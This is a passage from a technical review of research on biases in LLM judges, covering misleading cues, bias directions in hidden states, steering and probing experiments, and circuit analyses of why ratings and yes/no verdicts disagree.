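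Kimi's results are stranger. On the majority-opinion cue, Qwen alone was right 83.0% of the time and Kimi alone 87.5%, but Kimi was right only 40.0% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. Both models must have been right on their own on at least 70.5% of the questions, so Kimi got at least 30% of the questions wrong after reading Qwen's reasoning even though both had been right alone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) shows that fluent reasoning can persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer, but such persuasion can't explain errors where Qwen was right. Kimi may have overcorrected, or the experiment may have misread some of its answers.

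### What written reasons can contribute

Even an unfaithful reason can suggest what to test. Some biases appear in the reasons judges give. Ye and colleagues, for example, found judges praising answers for citations that were fake. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that chose an answer with citations tended to call it better supported or easier to verify. The study treats these reasons only as supporting evidence and uses controlled comparisons to measure the effect. BiasScope took candidate biases from judges' explanations of their mistakes, then tested them with counterfactual rewrites.

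Reasons also contain claims that a developer can check. If a judge writes that the short egg answer gives no cooking time when it does, the verdict needs review, whatever caused it. Checking these claims catches misreadings, but it doesn't catch selective use of true facts, as in the loan example, or information that is in the judge's hidden states but not in its stated reason.

A developer can test a judge's stated criteria against many of its verdicts at once. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has a judge compare answers on separate attributes, then fits a logistic regression that predicts its overall verdicts from those comparisons. Weights fitted to different halves of a judge's data were similar, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, and the regression correctly predicted about 82% of overall verdicts. If a judge emphasises accuracy in its reasons but its fitted weight on accuracy is small, the developer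 can investigate the discrepancy by editing the answers.

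## Directions in a judge's hidden states that carry a bias

A judge can respond to a cue without mentioning it in its written reasons, so some researchers look for the cue in the judge's hidden states. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues report that misleading cues move a judge's hidden state in characteristic directions. Pushing the state along those directions changes the score, and the same directions help predict which answers the judge will mark down.

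### Seven cues in two versions

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and social reasoning. Six models supplied the answers, one for each question. The researchers then wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for seven kinds of cue, which gave 63,000 altered answers in total. Seven judges graded the answers from 1 to 10, under a prompt that told them to be strict. The score shift is

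Δs = s(altered answer) − s(original answer)

so an answer that drops from 6 to 4 has a shift of −2. The table shows the average shifts for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score for the original answers was 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Favourable shift | Unfavourable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer consensus | 96% of reviewers rated the answer highly | 19% did | −0.46 | −1.56 |
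| Author identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | A known extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | An invented reference | Tags asking for citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | Wordier | Terser | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Review status | Carefully revised | Raw AI output that nobody has checked | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Named model | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Detached and technical | Emotional | +0.17 | −0.07 |

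Unfavourable cues lowered the average scores of all seven judges. On the test questions, Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell by an average of 0.85 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.36, while favourable cues raised them by 0.24 and 0.02. The averages for favourable cues exclude reviewer consensus and author identity, the two cues whose "favourable" versions lowered Llama's scores. Over all seven cues and the full dataset, Llama's average change was −0.70 for unfavourable cues and +0.07 for favourable ones.

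Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias in people. The judges had plenty of room to raise scores, so a ceiling doesn't explain the difference. But the two versions of a cue aren't equally strong. "A known extremist" is much more negative than "an LGBTQ+ advocate" is positive. Llama also gave answers lower scores when a note reported 96% approval, which suggests that something about such notes, apart from their message, lowers its scores. A neutral note, like the placebo in *Grounded but Not Immune*, would show how much of the 1.56-point fall comes from having a note at all.

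It is also debatable whether the consensus effect is a bias. Low ratings from other reviewers can be evidence about an answer that the judge can't check. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) distinguishes reference information, which may help to establish correctness, from majority opinions, which can sway a judge without providing reliable evidence. Invented ratings are clearly the second kind, but a judge can't distinguish them from real ones. The published prompts also have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges were given only the answer, they had even more reason to rely on other people's opinions.

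In response, Xu and colleagues had annotators compare 250 pairs of original and altered answers for each of four cues, including reviewer consensus. The annotators rated the two versions almost exactly equal in quality. However, they saw both versions together, so they could tell that the answer itself hadn't changed, while the judge saw one version at a time. A fairer comparison would have people grade a single answer with the note attached.

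The pattern across benchmarks is better evidence of a fault. A judge that used reviewers' opinions sensibly would rely on them most where its own knowledge was weakest. Llama instead lost 2.46 points on everyday common-sense questions and 2.13 on school science, but only 1.38 on graduate-level science and 1.03 on medical research. This may be partly because answers to easy questions start with higher scores, which can fall further.

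### Estimating a direction

For the internal analysis, Xu and colleagues used three judges whose hidden states they could read: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, for the original answer and its altered version. The difference between them is the displacement:

Δh = h(altered answer) − h(original answer)

They kept only the pairs in which the cue had shifted the score by at least two points in the expected direction. The simplest estimate of the bias direction is the average displacement over these pairs, rescaled to a length of 1:

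v = mean(Δh) / |mean(Δh)|

Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, but suppose they had only two and that three pairs had displacements of (4, 1), (6, −1) and (5, 0). The average is (5, 0), so v is (1, 0). The cue reliably raises the first number, while its effects on the second cancel out.

A few extreme pairs can skew an average, so the researchers tried five other ways to estimate the direction. Two also summarise the displacements. The other three draw a boundary between the hidden states of original answers and those of strongly displaced ones, and use the direction perpendicular to it.

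Estimates of the same kind are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91. The similarity between the two kinds is 0.55 to 0.65, far above the near-zero value expected for unrelated directions in a space of this size. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of a common axis. But a cosine of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees, so the two kinds of estimate give noticeably different directions. Both kinds also start from cases with large score shifts, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

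### How cues displace the hidden state

When Xu and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of Llama's hidden states, the original answers formed a tight cluster and most altered answers lay well away from it. Different cues moved the state in different directions. The length of the hidden state hardly changed, so a cue seems to mainly change its direction.

A single direction captures only part of a cue's effect on the hidden states. For the five cues that Xu and colleagues analysed this way, the main direction accounts for 39% to 47% of the variation in displacement between pairs, the first three for 71% to 79%, and the first five for 83% to 89%. They therefore describe each bias as occupying three to five dimensions, and use "the bias direction" as shorthand for a single representative direction.

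The pattern becomes clearer in later layers. The table's second column shows how many of the altered answers lie farther from the original answers than 90% of the originals do. The third column shows the similarity between two of the boundary estimates, and the fourth shows how well a classifier distinguishes displaced answers from original ones.

| Layer | Unusually far from the originals | Similarity of two estimates | Classifier AUC |
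|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 62% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 81% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 31 (last) | 87% | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The classifier does best in the middle layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies on superficial wording there, and that the later layers represent the bias more cleanly.

Displacement of the hidden state is weak evidence of bias on its own, because a model will normally represent the difference between two texts it reads. Favourable cues also displaced the hidden state, although most of them barely changed the score. Across the test set, a classifier detected unfavourable cues in answers almost perfectly (AUC 0.97), but predicting whether the score would fall was much harder.

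Another problem is that the hidden state in the late layers has to contain the score, which the judge is about to write. Every pair used to estimate the unfavourable directions includes a score drop of at least two points, so the direction might represent "this deserves a low score" as much as "reviewers disliked this". The clusters on the two-dimensional maps didn't line up with the scores, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But a two-dimensional map discards most of the information in 4,096 numbers and could miss a direction that encodes the score.

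Xu and colleagues defend their selection of pairs on the grounds that a cue which leaves the score unchanged causes no failure to explain. That is a fair reason to study the failures, but the other cases would make a useful comparison. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compare cases in which a cue changed a model's answer with cases in which the model resisted the same kind of cue:

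d = mean(h | gave way) − mean(h | resisted)

Every prompt contains a cue, so d can't simply represent the presence of one. The tests covered multiple-choice questions in five model families, with cues such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The directions distinguished the two outcomes on datasets not used to fit them, with average AUCs of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. These are lower than 0.97, but they come from a more relevant test. In four of the five families, the base model gave way on fewer than 5% as many questions as the assistant-trained version, so most of the susceptibility seems to come from that later training.

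### Steering in both directions

To test whether a bias direction affects the score, Xu and colleagues added it to the hidden state for an original answer and subtracted it from the state for an altered one:

h′ = h(original answer) + αv

h′ = h(altered answer) − αv

Because v has length 1, α is the distance the state moves. If v carries the effect of an unfavourable cue, the first edit should lower the score of an answer without the cue, and the second should restore the score of an answer that has it.

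If adding the direction lowers scores, the change may simply have disrupted the judge. Subtracting the direction is a useful second test because disruption is unlikely to bring lowered scores back to their original level. Testing an arbitrary direction of the same length controls for the size of the change, and testing the direction for a different cue shows whether the effect is specific to this cue.

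Xu and colleagues measured the shift in scores with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set. If every score falls by one point, the distance is 1. They used separate development data to choose the layer and α that shifted scores the most while meeting two conditions. At least 93% of outputs still had to be valid scores, and the ranking of the answers had to stay at least as close to the original as it did after adding the cue in writing.

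The table gives the distances for four unfavourable cues on Llama.

| Cue | Cue added in writing | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Arbitrary directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer consensus | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Review status | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Shifting the judge's hidden states along the bias directions changed scores 6 to 11 times as much as shifting them along arbitrary directions, so the size of the shift alone doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that the bias directions matter for scoring.

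The evidence that each direction represents a particular cue is weaker. Other cues' directions had about 40% to 45% of the effect of a cue's own direction, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the biases have a shared part and a part specific to each type. But the other directions still moved scores 72% to 91% as far as the written cue did. The comparison for citations is also unclear, because the figure of 1.62 comes from a classifier's direction at layer 30, while the researchers describe the swapped directions as principal components at layer 31. The citation cue's own principal component reached at most 0.84, not much above the 0.71 for the other cues.

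All four cues lower scores, so swapping them can't rule out a general "low score" direction. One test would be to build a direction from pairs in which the second answer scores lower because it is wrong. If that direction lowered scores as effectively as the consensus direction, much of the steering effect would have little to do with reviewers. An arbitrary direction wouldn't work for this test, because in such a large space it will almost always miss whatever part of the hidden state sets the score.

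The choice of layer makes this alternative more plausible. Xu and colleagues ran the adding test on six cues, and the last layer gave the strongest result for five of them. Very little processing remains after that layer except turning the hidden state into an output, so adding the direction there can change the score without changing how the judge weighs the note.

The middle layers provide better evidence, because a small push halfway through the model is more likely to affect the assessment itself than a large push at the last layer. At layer 15, a push of 5.7 along a consensus direction shifted scores by 1.74, close to the 1.66 produced by the written note. The strongest attack needed a push of 75.75 at the last layer.

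### Undoing the effect

Subtracting the direction closed 61% of the gap between altered and original scores for reviewer consensus, 62% for citations and 52% for review status. When the researchers estimated the directions on four fifths of the selected pairs and tested them on the rest, the figures fell to 51%, 54% and 45%, so the result isn't mainly due to testing on the pairs used to estimate the directions. However, the score had fallen by at least two points in all the selected pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to answers that the cue barely affected.

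A smaller Wasserstein distance also doesn't guarantee that individual scores are right. Suppose two answers originally scored 4 and 8, and steering swaps their scores. The distance is zero because the set of scores is unchanged, but both answers now have the wrong score. Xu and colleagues therefore also report how well the steered scores preserve the original ranking. For the best results above, the rank correlation was 0.81 for citations and 0.83 for review status, but only 0.67 for reviewer consensus.

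Xu and colleagues compared steering with asking a language model to rewrite the altered answer in neutral terms. Rewriting closed only 9% to 15% of the gap, which makes steering look very effective, but the 9% figure, for the consensus cue, suggests that the rewriter mostly failed at its task. That cue is a note at the end of an otherwise unchanged answer, so removing the note and keeping the answer, as instructed, would have restored the original text and closed the whole gap. Xu and colleagues point out that in practice a developer wouldn't know which text to delete. But a developer who worried about fake reviewer notes could look for them.

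A usable correction should also leave sound scores alone, which limits how strongly a developer can apply it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues chose a strength for each model that kept at least 90% of its correct answers correct. At that strength, subtracting their directions recovered only 7% to 20% of the answers that a cue had turned from right to wrong, compared with under 5% for an arbitrary direction. Xu and colleagues present steering mainly as a test of what the direction does rather than as a finished way to correct judges. The same caution applies to the self-preference vectors from Barzdukas and colleagues, which also overturned many deserved verdicts.

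### What steering leaves open

Xu and colleagues claim only that steering shows the direction is sufficient to change scores. It doesn't show that the judge normally uses the direction when it reads a cue.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that steering changed two models' answers without recreating the hidden states that the models normally use. They steered the models towards simple language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. The steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the change that a proper prompt for the task normally makes to the hidden state at the steered layer. At full strength, they produced 82% and 54% of the effect of copying in the hidden states from a proper prompt at all the remaining layers. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the natural size, the effect almost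 disappeared. Copying in the natural hidden state at the steered layer alone also did almost nothing.

These experiments cover only two combinations of model and task, and the same may not hold for judges. They do show why α should be compared with the displacement that a real cue causes along v. The tables for the adding test in *Inside the Unfair Judge* give α but not the size of that displacement, so a reader can't tell whether 75.75 is a typical movement or an extreme one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes this kind of check, comparing the disturbance from each intervention with the normal variation in hidden states and with the same intervention at a neighbouring token where the effect should be absent.

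Successful steering also doesn't show what a direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different vectors produced the same behaviour in two models. In Xu and colleagues' results, estimates about 53 degrees apart can also all move the scores. "The direction for reviewer consensus" is therefore a convenient name for one of several directions that have the intended effect.

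A patching test could show whether the judge's own movement along v carries the bias. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends swapping in activity from real inputs for this purpose, because steering can push a model into states that no real input produces. The analyst would run the judge on the altered answer and reset only the part of the hidden state that lies along v to its value for the original answer:

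h′ = h(altered) − [(h(altered) − h(original)) · v] v

The expression in square brackets is how far the cue moved the state along v. If the original answer's state is at 3 along v and the altered answer's is at 7, the edit moves the altered state back by 4, so α doesn't need tuning. If the score then returned to its original level, the judge's normal response to the cue would depend on that direction or on something else the edit changed. If the score stayed low, the bias would be reaching the output another way, perhaps through the other two to four dimensions. Xu and colleagues also name patching as the way to test whether the direction is part of the normal pathway, but leave it for separate work.

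It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other judges. The internal analysis covers three mid-sized open models, and most of the detailed results, including all the steering figures above, are for Llama. Each model arranges its hidden states differently, so Xu and colleagues rotated the three sets into a common space before comparing directions. The directions for the same cue had similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 between models, where unrelated directions would be near zero. A direction from one judge therefore gives some information about the matching direction in another, but probably not enough to reuse it without refitting.

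### Predicting which scores will fall

A direction can help detect failures even if it doesn't normally cause them. Xu and colleagues tried to predict from the hidden states for the altered answer alone whether an unfavourable cue would lower Llama's score by at least one point. They kept three benchmarks out of the training data: one on social reasoning, one on stereotypes and one on graduate-level science.

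The simple predictor uses the position of the hidden state along two estimates of the bias direction in each layer. The richer predictor combines these positions with many other measurements, using a large set of decision trees. For comparison, GPT-4o mini read the answer and estimated whether a judge would mark it down.

| Predictor | AUC, familiar benchmarks | AUC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
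| Position along the bias directions | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Richer model | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the text | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The richer model was better on familiar benchmarks but lost its advantage on new ones, probably because it had learned details of particular subjects. The simple predictor's performance dropped much less on new benchmarks. Its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 with five other choices of held-out benchmarks. GPT-4o mini's AUC over the whole test set was 0.63.

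The unseen benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven cues, often in the same words. The cues differ so much in strength that a predictor might do quite well just by recognising them, without any information about how the judge works. For example, it could forecast a fall when it detected the note about reviewers and no change when it detected an emotional tone. GPT-4o mini had no training examples, while the other two predictors were trained on thousands. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison, and a test with a new kind of cue would show whether the directions capture anything more general.

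Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, use stronger comparisons to study a different failure, in which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. They recorded the hidden state just before the judge gave its verdict on the first order, and trained a linear probe to predict whether swapping the answers would change the winner. They compared the probe with a baseline trained on the same examples, which combined the judge's stated confidence, its relative preference for the two possible verdict tokens, the difference in length between the answers, and the answer it chose.

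| Judge | Verdicts that flip on JudgeBench | Probe AUC | Rival AUC | Probe AUC on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The probe did better than the baseline for every judge, and it worked on MT-Bench without retraining. The baseline includes the judge's choice to account for position bias. If a judge favors the first answer, its verdicts for that answer are more likely to flip, so a probe could predict flips just by reading which answer the judge was about to choose. When Shaik and colleagues compared only verdicts for the same answer, the probe's lead grew to between 0.11 and 0.13. The hidden state therefore contains information about flips beyond the choice itself, though the probe may be detecting a closeness between the two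 answers that the judge's stated confidence doesn't reflect.

A developer could use such a probe to decide which comparisons to run in both orders, instead of running all of them twice. Shaik and colleagues haven't tested how many judgments this would save or how many flips it would miss. With an AUC of 0.62, as for Llama 3.1 8B on JudgeBench, the probe would miss many flips unless the developer reran most of the pairs. Both kinds of predictor also need access to the model's hidden states, so outside developers can't use them directly on a closed judge such as GPT-4.1.

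## Circuits that separate the judgement from the answer format

A judge's verdict can also change with the answer format the prompt asks for. Gemma 3 12B gave two closely matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue that one set of components in such a model forms a single judgement and another turns it into a number or a word, not always reliably. They tried to find both sets.

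The two answers in this example don't strictly conflict, since a judge that required at least 4 out of 5 to call two sentences similar would rate this pair 3 and answer "No" every time. But there is broader evidence of inconsistency. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and four small open models, all now old, and found that yes/no verdicts agreed poorly with ten-point ratings on all four criteria. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for a related conflict between single scores and pairwise verdicts. Whole-number scores discard information, so two answers can get the same score even when a direct comparison has a clear winner. This can happen even if the judge's output stage works perfectly.

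### How the circuit search works

Feldhus and colleagues studied five open models on five tasks: whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one statement follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful an answer from RewardBench is. Each task has a rating prompt, which asks for a number from 1 to 5, and a label prompt, which asks for yes or no. On MNLI, the labels are instead entailment, neutral and contradiction.

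The search compares pairs of prompts that have the same length and template but contain texts with opposite correct verdicts, such as a five-star and a one-star review. The output it tracks is the expected rating:

EV = Σ r × P(r)

Here P(r) is the probability the model assigns to rating r. If it assigns 10% to a rating of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the expected rating is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. The model would write "4", but the expected rating changes even when the probabilities shift too little to alter the written number.

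A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to a later one. The components are attention heads and MLP layers, which process each token's hidden state separately. Testing an edge directly means patching in its value from the good review while the model reads the bad one. But Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the CoLA task, and each would need its own run.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut that estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output depends on each internal number. The estimate is

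score = (S_good − S_bad) · ∇R

where S is the sending component's output in each run and ∇R is how fast the expected rating rises with each number that the receiving component reads. Suppose the sender outputs (3, 1) for the good review and (1, 2) for the bad one, a difference of (2, −1). If the expected rating rises by 0.2 per unit of the first number and 0.1 per unit of the second, the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Restoring this edge should therefore raise the expected rating by about 0.3.

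Feldhus and colleagues use the version from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), which scores each edge separately at every token position. Adding the scores across positions can hide an important edge, because a score of +100 at one word cancels −100 at another. This version also covers edges between different tokens, which a model needs to compare one sentence with another.

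The shortcut assumes that the expected rating changes linearly with the edge's value, and the error can be large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared such estimates with real patching in Llama 3.1 8B. For the five most important attention heads, the average error was 20% to 53% of the range of true effects, depending on the task.

Feldhus and colleagues therefore check their circuits with real patching. They run the model on one text, restore the highest-scoring edges to their values from the other text, and measure

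recovery = (EV_patched − EV_bad) / (EV_good − EV_bad)

A recovery of 1 means that the patched edges restore the full difference between the two ratings. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, patching 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of that difference, while patching random edges recovered almost none. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI and Yelp.

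High recovery shows that these edges carry the difference between the two texts, but not that they compute the judgement. Restoring a few edges just before the output would recover the rating even if the model had done all the evaluation earlier. This may be why five edges were enough for Gemma 3 27B on RewardBench, where the most important edges are in the deepest layers.

The exact edges also depend on the search method. Feldhus and colleagues compared their circuits with those from a slower method that tests edges one at a time, using ten pairs of MNLI prompts. The two methods shared only 2% to 3% of the edges that either selected, though this was still well above chance. They agreed more on components, at 16% for Qwen2.5 7B and 31% for Gemma 3 12B. Several different sets of edges may therefore carry the same judgement, so conclusions about components are safer than conclusions about particular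 edges.

### The shared evaluator and the format branches

To separate judgement from format, Feldhus and colleagues trace a second circuit for the label prompt on the same texts. They treat the parts found in both circuits as a shared evaluator, those found only in the rating circuit as the rating branch, and those found only in the label circuit as the label branch. They propose that the shared evaluator forms the judgement and the branches then translate it into the requested format.

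The order of the attention heads doesn't fit this account well. In Gemma 3 12B, the rating and label circuits for CoLA contain 17 heads in total, of which three are shared, nine are only in the rating circuit and five are only in the label circuit. The shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, the last three in the model, while eight of the nine rating-only heads are in layers 6 to 26. The requested format therefore seems to affect processing long before the output stage. The MLP layers fit better, since many of the shared ones are in the middle of the model. Some heads change groups between tasks, such as head 12 in layer 25, which is rating-only on CoLA but shared on STS-B.

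If the shared evaluator specialises in judgement, removing it should ruin judgements but mostly spare factual knowledge. Feldhus and colleagues set the outputs of its components to zero, then gave each model several knowledge tests. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers from the rest of the model. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine, where guessing scores 25%, and on PopQA, where the model completes simple factual sentences.

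| Model | Removed | Clinical: before → after | Clinical, random removal | PopQA: before → after | PopQA, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78% → 48% | 20% | 45% → 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 76% → 47% | 22% | 63% → 6% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79% → 18% | 56% | 60% → 50% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLPs | 88% → 85% | 63% | 62% → 54% | 54% |
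| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLPs | 79% → 82% | 80% | 59% → 46% | 62% |

On the clinical questions, removing the shared evaluator hurt performance no more than random removal did in four of the five models. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is a specialised module in those four but is entangled with general knowledge in Gemma 3 12B. Removing just the three shared heads from Gemma 3 12B lowered its clinical score from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no clear effect.

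The evidence for specialisation is weak because removing random components is an easy control to beat. It reduced Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to guessing, probably because random sets often include early MLP layers that all later layers depend on. A random set from the same depth as the shared evaluator would be a fairer control. Removing the evaluator also destroyed nearly all of Qwen2.5 7B's ability to recall simple facts, so those ten components clearly do much more than judge text. In Gemma 3 27B, neither kind of removal had much effect on the clinical questions, so that comparison is uninformative.

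The test of judgement itself isn't directly comparable. There, Feldhus and colleagues replaced the evaluator's edges with their values from the opposite text, and the judgements collapsed. But they had selected those edges because they expected such a swap to change the rating. To compare the two effects, they would need to set the same components to zero in both tests and include a random control for judgement as well.

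### Transferring a judgement between formats

The most direct test of the theory copies activity from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues run a model on a rating prompt with a good text (expected rating above 4) and store the activity of the shared evaluator. They then insert that activity while the model reads a label prompt with a bad text, which it would normally label negatively. If the shared evaluator carries the judgement in a form that works for both formats, the label should change to "Yes" or "Entailment".

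The table shows how often it did. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer, and there is no result for Llama 3.1 8B on STS-B.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 91.7%* | 0% |
| MNLI | 99.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| STS-B | 100% | – | 50.0% | 5.1% | 96.8% |
| Yelp | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
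| RewardBench | 100% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 41.2% | 5.3%* |

For Qwen2.5 7B on MNLI, the average probability of "Entailment" rose from 3.4% to 88.0%. The model never answered "5", so the label prompt still determined the form of the answer. But the transfer changed fewer than half the labels in 16 of the 24 combinations. Among the other models, the only result above 50% that doesn't rest on a very small sample is Gemma 3 27B on STS-B.

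Even a successful transfer doesn't show that the evaluator carries a finished judgement. The inserted activity comes from a different text, and many of the shared MLP layers process the words of that text. The transfer may therefore make the model process the good text instead of the bad one, and then judge it afresh. One could check this by asking an unrelated question, such as whether the text mentions a lake. If the transfer changed that answer too, it would be moving the content of the text as well as any judgement. Another useful control would be to insert activity from a one-star rating, which should leave the negative label unchanged.

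### A selective output stage or a format-specific evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failed transfers to the output stage. They think the shared evaluator sends a stable judgement to every format, but some label branches don't respond to the inserted pattern. They suggest one reason is that several competing labels can split the signal so that none dominates. In Gemma 3 27B, the late components on MNLI spread their support fairly evenly over three labels, with the strongest getting 2.7 times as much as the weakest. On STS-B, the ratio was about 19. This fits the model's failure on MNLI and success on STS-B.

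However, the number of labels explains little of the wider pattern. Qwen2.5 7B changed almost every MNLI verdict even though MNLI has three labels, while Gemma 3 27B changed none on CoLA, which has two. A split signal should also raise the probability of "Entailment" somewhat, even if another label remains more likely. In Gemma 3 27B that probability stayed at 8.0% after the transfer, and in Qwen2.5 14B it rose only from 4.2% to 4.9%.

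Alternatively, the evaluator's activity may depend on the format. The same components can take part in both circuits but represent the judgement differently in each. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge but reject this possibility, partly because steering works across tasks. They average the difference in the evaluator's activity between high-rated and low-rated texts on one task, then add twice that average while the model rates texts from another. For example, steering with the average difference from grammar ratings raises similarity ratings.

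In all of those successes, the direction was derived from rating prompts and applied to rating prompts. Steering fails when the direction comes from label prompts. The table shows the average expected rating on STS-B before steering and with each kind of direction.

| Model | Before steering | Direction from ratings on another task | Direction from yes/no labels on STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
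| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

This result favours the alternative. The model produces a rating in both cases, so the output stage is the same, and it responds to a suitable direction. The difference is in the direction itself, which depends more on the format than on the task. The rating direction might not represent quality. It is computed from the difference between high and low ratings, so it could partly mean "write a high number", which would explain why it works for every rating task but can't be obtained from yes/no prompts. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the yes/no directions might also be too weak or come from token positions that match the rating prompt poorly.

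Transferring whole activity patterns from label prompts to rating prompts gives similar results. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but the average rise exceeded 0.1 points in only eight. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the written number rarely changes because the judgement spreads over five competing ratings, but a favourable judgement spread over ratings of 4 and 5 would still produce a high expected rating. Qwen2.5 7B's expected rating rose only from 1.57 to 1.84 on RewardBench and fell from 2.29 to 1.65 on CoLA, although nearly every transfer in the other direction succeeded on four tasks.

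A third possibility is that some transfers copied too little of the model. The evaluator used in the removal tests has ten components in Qwen2.5 7B but only two in Qwen2.5 14B and three in Gemma 3 27B. The number of components can't be the whole explanation, because transfers mostly failed in Llama 3.1 8B, where the evaluator has eight.

For most of these models, the evidence fits a shared set of components whose activity depends on the format better than it fits one stable judgement with an unreliable output stage. Qwen2.5 7B's results on label prompts are the best support for the original theory. If the judgement were the same in every format, developers would only need to repair the output stage to make the answers agree, but if the format changes the judgement itself, they also have to decide which format gives the better judgement.

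### From detecting an error to writing a rating

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) trace a judgement through the layers within a single answer format. They study Themis, built on Llama 3 8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral 7B, both trained specifically as judges. Each model has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and rates news summaries from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o added one error to each summary. Four kinds of error affect readability (wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and jumbled order), and four affect accuracy (swapped names, changed numbers or dates, mismatched pronouns, and negations or opposites). Vasava and Jiang run the judge on the faulty summary, restore activity from the clean one at a chosen layer and token, and measure recovery with the same kind of ratio as before. If the error lowers the expected rating from 4 to 3 and restoring one layer raises it to 3.3, that layer's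 effect is 0.3.

They find two stages, one below layer 15 and one from layer 15 upwards. In the first, the MLP layers have their largest effects at the altered word, in layers 0 to 5. Attention then appears to compare the word with its context. The effects of attention spread to the next two or three tokens for wrong prepositions, but for names and numbers they stay at the altered word and peak in the middle layers. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carries the information to the last token, where the judge will write its rating. In the second stage, MLP layers at that last token combine the information into a rating.

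The evidence that information moves to the last token is stronger than the evidence that the model makes a comparison. Restoring early activity at a misspelled word partly undoes the misspelling, so it would raise the rating whether or not those layers detect errors. Vasava and Jiang also removed attention heads one at a time. In Themis, about 30% of the heads that affected the verdict were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share expected if those heads were spread evenly across layers. Some heads lowered the rating in response to the error and others counteracted this, so no single head determines the verdict.

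The logit lens shows where the rating settles by applying the model's final output step to the hidden state at each layer. This gives the probabilities of the five ratings if the model stopped there. The rating emerges abruptly at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus for all eight kinds of error. The layers were the same on a second collection of news summaries.

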